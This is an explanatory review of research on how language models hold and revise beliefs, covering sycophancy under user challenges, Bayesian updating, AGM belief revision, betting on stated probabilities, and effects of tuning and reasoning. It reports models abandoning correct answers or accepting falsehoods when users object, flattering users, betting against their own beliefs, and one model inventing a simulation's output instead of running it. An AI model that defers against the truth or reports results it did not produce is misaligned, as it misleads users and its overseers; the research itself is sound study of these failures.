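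UNESCO and University College London tested for the same weakness on climate science in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a republished UN News story, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some accepted falsehoods, such as that climate change is not mainly due to carbon dioxide.

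About 80% of the right answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If 20 out of 100 right answers changed, that would be about 16, but if 90 changed, it would be about 72. This doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence, because the later challenges were only used on answers that had survived the first one.

The best models in the report answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. For challenges to leave its overall accuracy unchanged, a model that accurate would have to correct wrong answers at 7 to 24 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. The challenge test started only from right answers, so it didn't measure how often the same pressure would have corrected a mistake.

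### What counts as a bare challenge

A small change in wording can turn a bare challenge ("I think you are wrong") into one that suggests an alternative ("I think the answer is Sydney"). *Not One Belief* found that, for short factual answers, the alternative the user names accounts for almost all of the effect on the model's answer. Studies that combine the two kinds of challenge can therefore overstate how much disagreement alone affects a model.

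*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies this problem in SycEval, a benchmark for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. One SycEval prompt challenges the model after it has answered, without naming an alternative. Another, sent before the model has answered, asks why a particular answer is correct. Comparing the two is supposed to show whether timing matters, but the prompts also differ in whether the user names an answer. Adding "I think the answer is..." to the later challenge makes the comparison fairer. The original challenge also uses three exclamation marks to demand a "CONCISE response", so the tests include calmer versions.

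The usual explanation for these changes is that models learn to treat a challenge as a sign of error. *Not One Belief* cites work that traces sycophancy partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement. It also cites work that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic examples.

A user's challenge can be some evidence that an answer is wrong, because people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose they do so three times as often, and a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question. Its odds of being right are 9 to 1 before the challenge and 3 to 1 after it, so it should lower its confidence to 75% and keep its answer. If it had been only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 33% and it should switch. So switching after "Are you sure?" can be rational, but it is probably irrational when the model was nearly certain of its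 answer.

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a test that doesn't depend on how informative the challenges are. On average, a model should not abandon its answer when challenged more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Both deferential and stubborn models can pass, which is reasonable because the right amount of deference may depend on the task and the user. But a model that abandoned every answer would also pass, so the test result has to be considered together with the flip rates.

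### Which beliefs give way

Models seem to abandon correct answers more readily in some subjects than in others. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and models changed their answers more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. Because these challenges included arguments, the results are weaker evidence of how models respond to disagreement alone.

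*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) looks for differences in stability between individual beliefs. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" when each is considered separately, but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France.

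Their measure, *graded belief stability*, adapts a theory of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in which a belief must remain probable given anything else the believer doesn't reject. For a statement *P* that the model believes, it is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where *x* ranges over the other statements the model doesn't reject and *t* is a threshold for belief. A score of 0.88 means that the belief survives 88% of these statements.

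The researchers read these beliefs from the model's internal activity instead of its answers, using probes trained to sort statements into true, false and neither. A statement counts as believed if the probe's most likely label is "true", and as not rejected if that label is "true" or "neither". To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), they run a probe on the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs, which can be below 50% because there are three labels.

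They applied the measure to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical scores were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the definitions of words. A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

Most of the statements about cities concern other cities, so they have no logical bearing on where Oslo is. A low score may therefore mainly mean that irrelevant text disturbs the probe's reading, rather than that the belief conflicts with others. Every *x* also counts equally, so a serious competing claim such as "Oslo is in Sweden" has no more weight than a remark about an invented city.

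To find out whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false and then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. If *u*₀ is the probability of the model's first answer and *u*ₖ is the probability of that same answer after *k* challenges, the movement is

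$$M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} |u_k - u_{k-1}|$$

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models for each subject, or 83.3% of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for definitions. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. The combinations aren't independent evidence, because they share many statements and the same statements tend to be fragile across models.

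*M* also doesn't distinguish rises in confidence from falls. If the probability of the first answer falls from 90% to 85%, 80% and then 75%, *M* is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the probability goes from 90% to 95%, back to 90% and then to 95% again, although the second model ends up more confident than it began. The experiment therefore supports a link between low stability and fluctuating confidence, but it doesn't establish that less stable beliefs are more likely to flip.

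## How models revise beliefs when given evidence

*Belief revision* is the change in a model's expressed belief after new evidence appears in the prompt. A question like "Are you sure?" gives the model almost no reason to change its answer, but a test result or a new fact may make it a mistake to keep the old one. To judge a revision, testers need a standard for which beliefs should change and by how much.

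### Two standards

*Bayes' rule* is the standard for probabilities. If H is a claim and E is the evidence, the new probability of H is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and the result is the *posterior*. The *likelihoods* are the chances of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

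Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an infection. She orders a test that comes back positive for 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. After a positive result, her probability should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

After a negative result, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

The *AGM postulates* are the standard for statements that someone simply accepts or doesn't. They are named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. The main ones for learning something new are:

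- The person accepts the new statement.
- Her revised beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- If the new statement is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps all of them and adds whatever follows.
- Two logically equivalent statements lead to the same revision.

Similar postulates apply when a person gives up a statement. She must stop accepting it, unless it is a logical truth, and she may not gain new beliefs in the process.

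In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) describe someone who knows that Tweety is a bird and concludes that it flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, she should drop that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird. The postulates often leave open which old belief to drop.

The first AGM postulate requires a person to accept a new statement whoever makes it, whereas Bayes' rule lets her give the statement little weight if its source is often wrong.

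### The average of future beliefs

Before the doctor sees the result, she expects a positive one with probability 0.38 and a negative one with probability 0.62. Her average posterior is therefore

$$0.38 \times \frac{0.24}{0.38} + 0.62 \times \frac{0.06}{0.62} = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30$$

which is her prior. This is the *martingale property*: a Bayesian's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she expected to be at 40% on average tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be at 40% today.

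Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test models. They showed a model a series of observations, such as 50 flips of a biased coin, and had it generate more flips. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so they shouldn't change the model's predictions on average.

When the models generated only 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 was the main exception. The models deviated more often with 100 flips. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on invented records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

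The failures on long series may overstate the problem. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small probability *p* of a lapse at each step has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ of at least one lapse in *m* steps. If *p* is 1%, this probability is 22% for 25 flips and 63% for 100.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question many times in a row, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given to the question alone in separate runs.

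A stable probability can still be inaccurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answers from the repeated series. Adding the five earlier answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The probabilities might also settle because the model copies its previous answers. Even a model that ignored all evidence would have the martingale property, since its probabilities would never change.

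### Updating on medical measurements

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models revise their beliefs by the right amount when given new evidence. They gave seven models some of the measurements from a patient's record, such as blood glucose and number of pregnancies, and read the probability of diabetes from the answer token. They then revealed the remaining measurements and read the probability again. They also had each model estimate how likely those remaining measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

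Across 767 records, the mean squared gap between the calculated and actual posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Pal and colleagues take the square roots and report mismatches of about 24% for Llama and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. Their abstract gives an average difference of up to 30%. The 50% and 30% figures could both be right, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For example, if a quarter of the gaps were 100 percentage points and the rest were zero, the average gap would be 25 points and the root mean square would be 50.

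The extra measurements also made every model except GPT-4o worse at predicting the diagnosis. The posteriors these models gave were less accurate than their priors and less accurate than the posteriors calculated with Bayes' rule. The second comparison doesn't prove that the models' likelihoods were good. If a model gave nearly the same likelihood with and without diabetes, its calculated posterior would be close to its prior, which was already more accurate than the posterior it gave.

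Having to answer with a single letter may have made the models look worse than they are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models with and without reasoning. They had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments, and the prompt stated every probability they needed. Their posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but the newer models' posteriors were almost exact when they reasoned before answering.

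In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but made up the output instead of running it. With access to Python, it wrote the simulation and came close to the right posterior. Current models can therefore apply Bayes' rule when they have the numbers and room to calculate. The diabetes test is harder in one way, because the model has to supply the likelihoods itself.

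Models can sometimes update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that, in a scenario about doctors, nurses and gender, two models' posteriors were close to the ones implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But the order of the questions substantially affected the answers.

### When the model's own numbers are wrong

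In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. They measured how far each deviated from Bayes' rule, a quantity they call the *information processing gap*. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristics often led to better task results than exact Bayesian calculation.

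A model can follow Bayes' rule and still reach the wrong answer, because the rule guarantees only that a posterior fits the prior and the likelihoods. Suppose a model believes that an infection test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 20% of others, but the real figures are 60% and 40%. If the model starts with a 30% probability that a patient is infected, Bayes' rule raises it to 63% after a positive result, when the right answer is 39%. A model that moved only to 40% would contradict its own likelihoods but be nearly right.

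Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. In the diabetes test, by contrast, the calculated posterior was usually better than the model's direct answer. So forcing a model to follow Bayes' rule may or may not make it more accurate.

### Acting on a belief and defending it

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models bet in line with their beliefs. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, including whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first recorded the model's probability, then told it the market's probability and had it bet up to $100. In one version of the test, the model had to maximise the logarithm of its wealth. If its probability *p* is above the market's probability *m*, the best share of its money to bet on "yes" is

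$$\frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

The market gave the revenue question 45.4%, so a model that believed 55.4% should have bet $18.30 on "yes".

The models bet on the side favoured by their stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their beliefs on most questions. Most models could do the task in principle, since every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss and the market's odds were wrong. The bets also weren't random, because their direction changed little when the model's goal was changed to maximising expected money.

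One possible explanation is that the belief changed between the two steps, because the betting prompt told the model to form a new estimate and included the market's probability. But a model that moved only part of the way towards the market should still have bet on the same side. It would switch sides only if it overshot the market's probability, or if its estimate was close to the market's and varied between prompts.

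In the third experiment, Pal and colleagues challenged the models' answers with phrases such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." They used the standard from *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, by which a model shouldn't give up confident answers more often than unsure ones. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A score of 1 means the share always rises with confidence. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for the closed-weight models.

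| Model | Rank correlation | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61% | 27% |

GPT-4o mini's behaviour was the most consistent with its confidence, but it kept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least consistent of the four and the best at giving up only wrong answers. (Giving up a wrong answer doesn't mean finding the right one.)

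The scores also depend on how the tester measures confidence. On short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues used token probabilities and 0.64 when they used how often its answer appeared in repeated samples. Telling models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about others generally helped a little.

Across the seven models, those that followed Bayes' rule more closely on the diabetes task were also more accurate and better calibrated on it, with rank correlations of 0.96. Calibration was a much weaker predictor of betting, with correlations between −0.46 and 0.25. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations well, but the results give little evidence that a well-calibrated model will act on its stated probabilities.

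### Withdrawing a conclusion

Wilie and colleagues built a benchmark called *Belief-R* to test revision without probabilities. It adapts an experiment from psychology in which people drop a valid conclusion after learning something new. A typical question starts with two premises:

1. If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
2. She has an essay to finish.

The model should conclude from the first two premises that she will study late. It then sees one of two versions of a third premise. One is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", which suggests that the library might close, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late. The other says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This only adds another reason to study, so the model should keep its original conclusion.

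Belief-R has 1,074 questions where new evidence should change the answer and 670 where it shouldn't. A model's score is its average accuracy on the two kinds. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the best scored about 50%. A model that never changed its answer would also score 50%, with 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. Many smaller models did almost exactly that. Models that were better at changing their answers tended to be worse at keeping them, and prompting them to reason step by step hardly helped.

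Some of these failures are debatable. In strict logic, adding premises never makes a valid conclusion invalid. The premise about the library's opening hours doesn't contradict anything the model already accepts, so under the AGM postulates it should also keep its conclusion. People drop the conclusion because they take the first premise to have unstated exceptions. The expected answers come from five annotators per question, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the total. Belief-R therefore measures whether models revise as people do, not whether they revise logically.

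Evidence can also be withdrawn, as when a newspaper retracts a report. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests how models respond. Some retractions should change the model's answer, while others leave enough evidence to support the original one, so a model can't pass by always changing its answer or always repeating it.

### Evidence in the prompt against trained knowledge

A model's prior beliefs come mostly from training, and evidence in the prompt can conflict with them. The revised belief should depend on the strength of both. For example, a single odd measurement shouldn't overturn well-established physics, but a recent election result should replace an old one.

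Models sometimes give evidence in the prompt too much weight. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for generating and testing scientific hypotheses, gives an example of a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis. After the model saw experimental evidence, the probability it assigned to the hypothesis fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. Using Bayes' rule to combine the same prior and evidence gave 0.74. The paper suggests that instruction tuning may be responsible, but one example can't establish that.

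Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that a series of coin flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a long enough series should outweigh a description that might be wrong. They also found that the models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors came from bad priors. A model could therefore respond correctly to the evidence and still give a wrong final probability.

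Models struggle with conflicting evidence, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) speculates that this is because their training text consists mostly of well-supported claims and correct explanations, so they see few examples of how to handle misleading or coincidental evidence. The experiments with implanted beliefs showed that facts learned in further training can be harder to dislodge than facts in a prompt.

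### Stubbornness, over-updating and deference

A model that ends up with the wrong probability may have updated too little, updated too much or trusted the source too much. The infection example shows how to distinguish the first two errors. The table compares a Bayesian with three people who make mistakes, all four starting from a prior of 0.30. The average weights the two results by their actual chances, 38% and 62%.

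| | After a positive test | After a negative test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Never updates | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Counts the prior twice | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

People who ignore their prior drift towards 50% on average, while those who count it twice drift further in the direction they already leaned. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses two statistics to detect these patterns. One is the *martingale score*, the slope of a line that predicts changes in belief from prior beliefs. It is negative if low probabilities tend to rise and high ones tend to fall, which indicates over-reaction, and positive if beliefs become entrenched.

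The other statistic, *excess movement*, is the amount beliefs move minus the amount their uncertainty falls. Movement is usually measured as the squared change in the probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). In the table, the Bayesian's average movement and average fall in uncertainty are both 0.067, so her excess is zero. The excess is about 0.05 for the person who ignores the prior and −0.04 for the one who counts it twice. The models in the biochemical tasks over-reacted. They seemed to overwrite most of their prior when they saw the first piece of data, and their later updates were closer to the right size.

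Both statistics are also zero for the person who never updates, so to detect complete stubbornness, testers have to compare each update with the correct one. The correlation between the two isn't enough, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. The slope of its updates against the correct ones would be 0.5 instead of 1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured this slope for Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. It was about 1 in the early rounds and fell later, so the model increasingly under-reacted.

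A model can give too little weight to both new evidence and base rates in the same task. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* reports that, in a poker test, Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about an opponent's hand were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's bets together implied. The model also neglected how common different kinds of hands are. It therefore seems wrong to describe a model as simply too slow or too quick to change its beliefs.

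Testing for deference requires another comparison, in which the statement stays the same and the source changes. Suppose someone tells the model that the patient is infected. If that person is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient is infected, the model should move from 30% to 63%, as it would after the positive test. If the person is right only half the time, the statement carries no information and the model should stay at 30%. A model that moves to 63% in both cases is deferring to the speaker, because it ignores the speaker's reliability. A simpler version of this test is to challenge the model's answer without giving a reason.

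### Teaching models to update

Developers can train a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues introduced this method, *Bayesian teaching*, with a task in which an assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it doesn't know. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then sees which flight the user preferred, which is evidence of how much the user cares about each feature.

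Because the task is simple, a program can calculate the exact posterior over the user's preferences and recommend the flight with the highest expected value. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training a model on these recommendations by supervised fine-tuning. The alternative is to train it on the flights the user actually preferred.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the users' actual choices. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance. The program's guesses are sometimes wrong, but they may be better training examples because they depend only on what the assistant has seen,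 while a user's actual choice also depends on preferences the assistant can't yet know.

The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other trained model. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence is otherwise the same.

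Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity. The Bayesian-trained model's estimates were closer to the program's. Copying them into the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained model's. The training had apparently improved both the model's beliefs about the user and its ability to act on them.

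A short program can already solve the flight task, so a model's score on it matters less than whether the skill transfers to other tasks. According to *BASIL* (2025), the benefits of training on an ideal Bayesian's predictions appear to extend beyond the training task. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the transfer that Qiu and colleagues studied as transfer between user-assistant interactions. Such transfer is weaker evidence about tasks like diagnosis, where a model must also estimate for itself how likely each symptom would be.

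## What scale, instruction tuning and reasoning training change

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, tuning and how much it reasons, so comparing two products can't show which of these affects consistency. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), for example, reasoning models scored much lower than separately trained chat models on a trait the paper calls warm restraint. But when the researchers turned reasoning on and off in 11 models without changing the weights, reasoning significantly lowered the score in none and raised it in three.

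### Larger models

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 on reworded questions. The table shows their results with reasoning switched off. "Changed" is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings. Cohen's kappa, calculated from their figures, corrects for chance agreement.

| Parameters | Maths: right | Maths: changed | Maths: kappa | Misconceptions: right | Misconceptions: changed | Misconceptions: kappa |
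|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 0.63 | 20.4% | 21.9% | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 0.61 | 16.9% | 23.1% | 0.62 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 0.66 | 35.7% | 19.0% | 0.71 |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 0.66 | 47.4% | 15.7% | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 0.72 | 62.6% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 0.67 | 65.2% | 13.7% | 0.74 |

On grade-school mathematics, the share of changed labels fell by about three quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but kappa stayed about the same. So the larger models were more consistent mainly because they were right more often. On questions about popular misconceptions, consistency rose somewhat more than the change in accuracy would explain. Part of that rise could be an artefact, because two different wrong answers are both labelled "incorrect" and so count as a match.

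Other model families also show small gains. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) measured consistency by whether answers entail one another. Llama 2's chat models scored 21.8 at 7 billion parameters, 21.7 at 13 billion and 30.4 at 70 billion.

### When larger models did worse

Language models used to get worse at negation as they got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test with questions such as "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed at random, and in many model series, including GPT-3, larger models did worse than random. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found that average accuracy over plain and negated prompts stayed near 50% at every size, as if the models were ignoring the negation.

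A little algebra shows how knowing more can hurt. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of plain two-option questions right and takes the "not" into account in a share *h* of the negated ones. Its accuracy on the negated questions is

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2h-1)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *h* is below one half, accuracy on negated questions falls as *a* rises. A model that always ignores "not" scores 40% on these questions when *a* is 60%, and 10% when *a* is 90%. Accuracy recovers only once the model notices most negations, which could explain why one tuned version of GPT-3 first got worse and then improved as model size increased.

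Hasan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which only instruction tuning eased the problem. There is little more recent evidence comparing models within the same family. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL clearly beat the 8-billion-parameter version on negated questions about aerial and satellite images. The test is narrow, but it suggests that larger models still don't always handle negation better.

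### Tuned models are firmer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of open models from base model to release, 13 versions in all. They measured how firmly a model held a multiple-choice answer by its lead over the runner-up:

$$\log p(\text{first choice}) - \log p(\text{second choice})$$

Training after the base stage made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, but accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four datasets.

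*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on difficult exam questions and found that the tuned models were overconfident. For Gemma 3 12B, calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.02 to 0.53 after tuning, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. In the other six pairs, the tuned model was also much less calibrated than the base model.

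The training objectives may explain why calibration differs between training stages. Suppose a model can't tell a group of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to "yes". Training to predict text maximises 0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.7. Reinforcement learning with one point per right answer maximises 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) accordingly predicts calibration after ordinary pretraining and supervised tuning, but not after reinforcement learning or preference training.

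When a model puts more probability on its preferred answer, its repeated answers to one prompt agree more often, but its answers to different wordings of the same question can agree less often. For example, a base model might give "yes" a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. Two sampled answers would then agree about half the time, whether or not the wording changed. If tuning moved these probabilities to 95% and 5%, answers to the same wording would agree 90.5% of the time and answers to different wordings 9.5% of the time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a milder version of this effect in Llama 2, where the chat model was more sensitive to paraphrase than its base model. Few studies make this comparison, so it is unclear how far the result applies to newer models.

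### Why tuned models still give way

A user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the log-odds by more than the original answer's lead over the suggested one. Yao and colleagues call this shift the *push*. When they put "I think the answer is B" in front of the question, tuned models changed their answers less often than base models because their leads were larger, not because the push was smaller. Base models already gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger.

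De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 23 pairs of base and tuned models. On identical items, tuning cut the rate at which models switched to a wrong answer from 23.3% to 16.3%. The benefit depended on model size. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. However, when measured relative to the spread of each model's own leads, the tuned versions were no more resistant to pressure. Larger tuned models gave way less often than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among base models.

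The results differ when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every tuned version abandoned more. Released models gave up 6–52% of answers even among the fifth they held most firmly. When the user instead named an alternative, tuned models adopted it for 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Qwen2.5 was the only released model that rarely gave up its firmest answers.

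The base models may have kept their answers by simply repeating the letter already in the text, rather than out of conviction. The experiment also covers only single-letter answers and one objection. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that cues, including hints and fake earlier replies, generally swayed base models much less than tuned ones.

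Preference training can produce both the steadiness and the bending. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), its usual form maximises a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for reply *y* to prompt *x*, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The best solution multiplies the earlier odds between two replies by

$$e^{(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))/\beta}$$

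Suppose a reward gap makes this factor 20. If the prompt contains no objection and the model gives the reply raters prefer 60% of the time, training raises that to 97%. If the prompt contains an objection and raters prefer replies that agree with it, a model that kept its answer 90% of the time before training keeps it 31% of the time afterwards. Because the reward depends on the whole prompt, the same training can make a model's answers more consistent when nobody objects and more likely to change when somebody does.

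This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of deference in open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each training stage. The table averages the results over the three models.

| | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
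| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in agreement and flattery came from supervised tuning on example replies, but deference on factual questions fell. Differences in how the models were challenged matter when comparing the 68% for base models with Yao and colleagues' result, which it seems to contradict. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that argued for another answer and escalated to citations, and claims in a prompt have some influence even on base models' answers.

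Tuning may also amplify mechanisms already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the network components that move information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads that contributed most to agreement in the tuned model had less than half as much effect in the base model. Choosing heads by their effect in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, but early heads as a group also had more effect after tuning.

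### Reasoning on and off

Many recent models can answer with or without written reasoning. Comparing the two modes shows the effect of the written steps, but not of reasoning training, because both modes use the same weights. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied the training itself and found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more overconfident.

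Written reasoning steps can make a model's answers more consistent or less. They let the model recall related facts before it answers, such as the hemispheres of India and Argentina in the question about the Ajay River. But they can also make its answers vary between runs. Without reasoning, greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time. With reasoning, if 60% of the sampled chains lead firmly to yes and 40% firmly to no, two runs agree only 52% of the time, even when the model picks the most likely final token. If checking facts brings 95% of chains to the same answer, two runs agree 90.5% of the time.

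Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 was more consistent with reasoning on in some cases and less consistent in others. Each cell gives the share of changed labels with reasoning off, then on.

| Parameters | Maths | Misconceptions | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7% → 12.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 9.1% → 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4% → 7.2% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 21.8% → 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% → 3.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
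| 8 billion | 4.8% → 2.8% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 16.3% → 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 3.3% → 3.1% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 4.1% → 3.1% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 15.0% → 20.5% |

Reasoning made models of every size more consistent on mathematics and misconceptions. On obscure facts it made four of the six models less consistent, probably because reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned. These models got at most 5% of the obscure questions right with or without reasoning, so most changes in their answers were between declining and answering incorrectly. The smallest model looked stable without reasoning because it declined 90% of the time. The results with and without reasoning also cover somewhat different questions, since Faghih and colleagues kept only answers on which their judges agreed.

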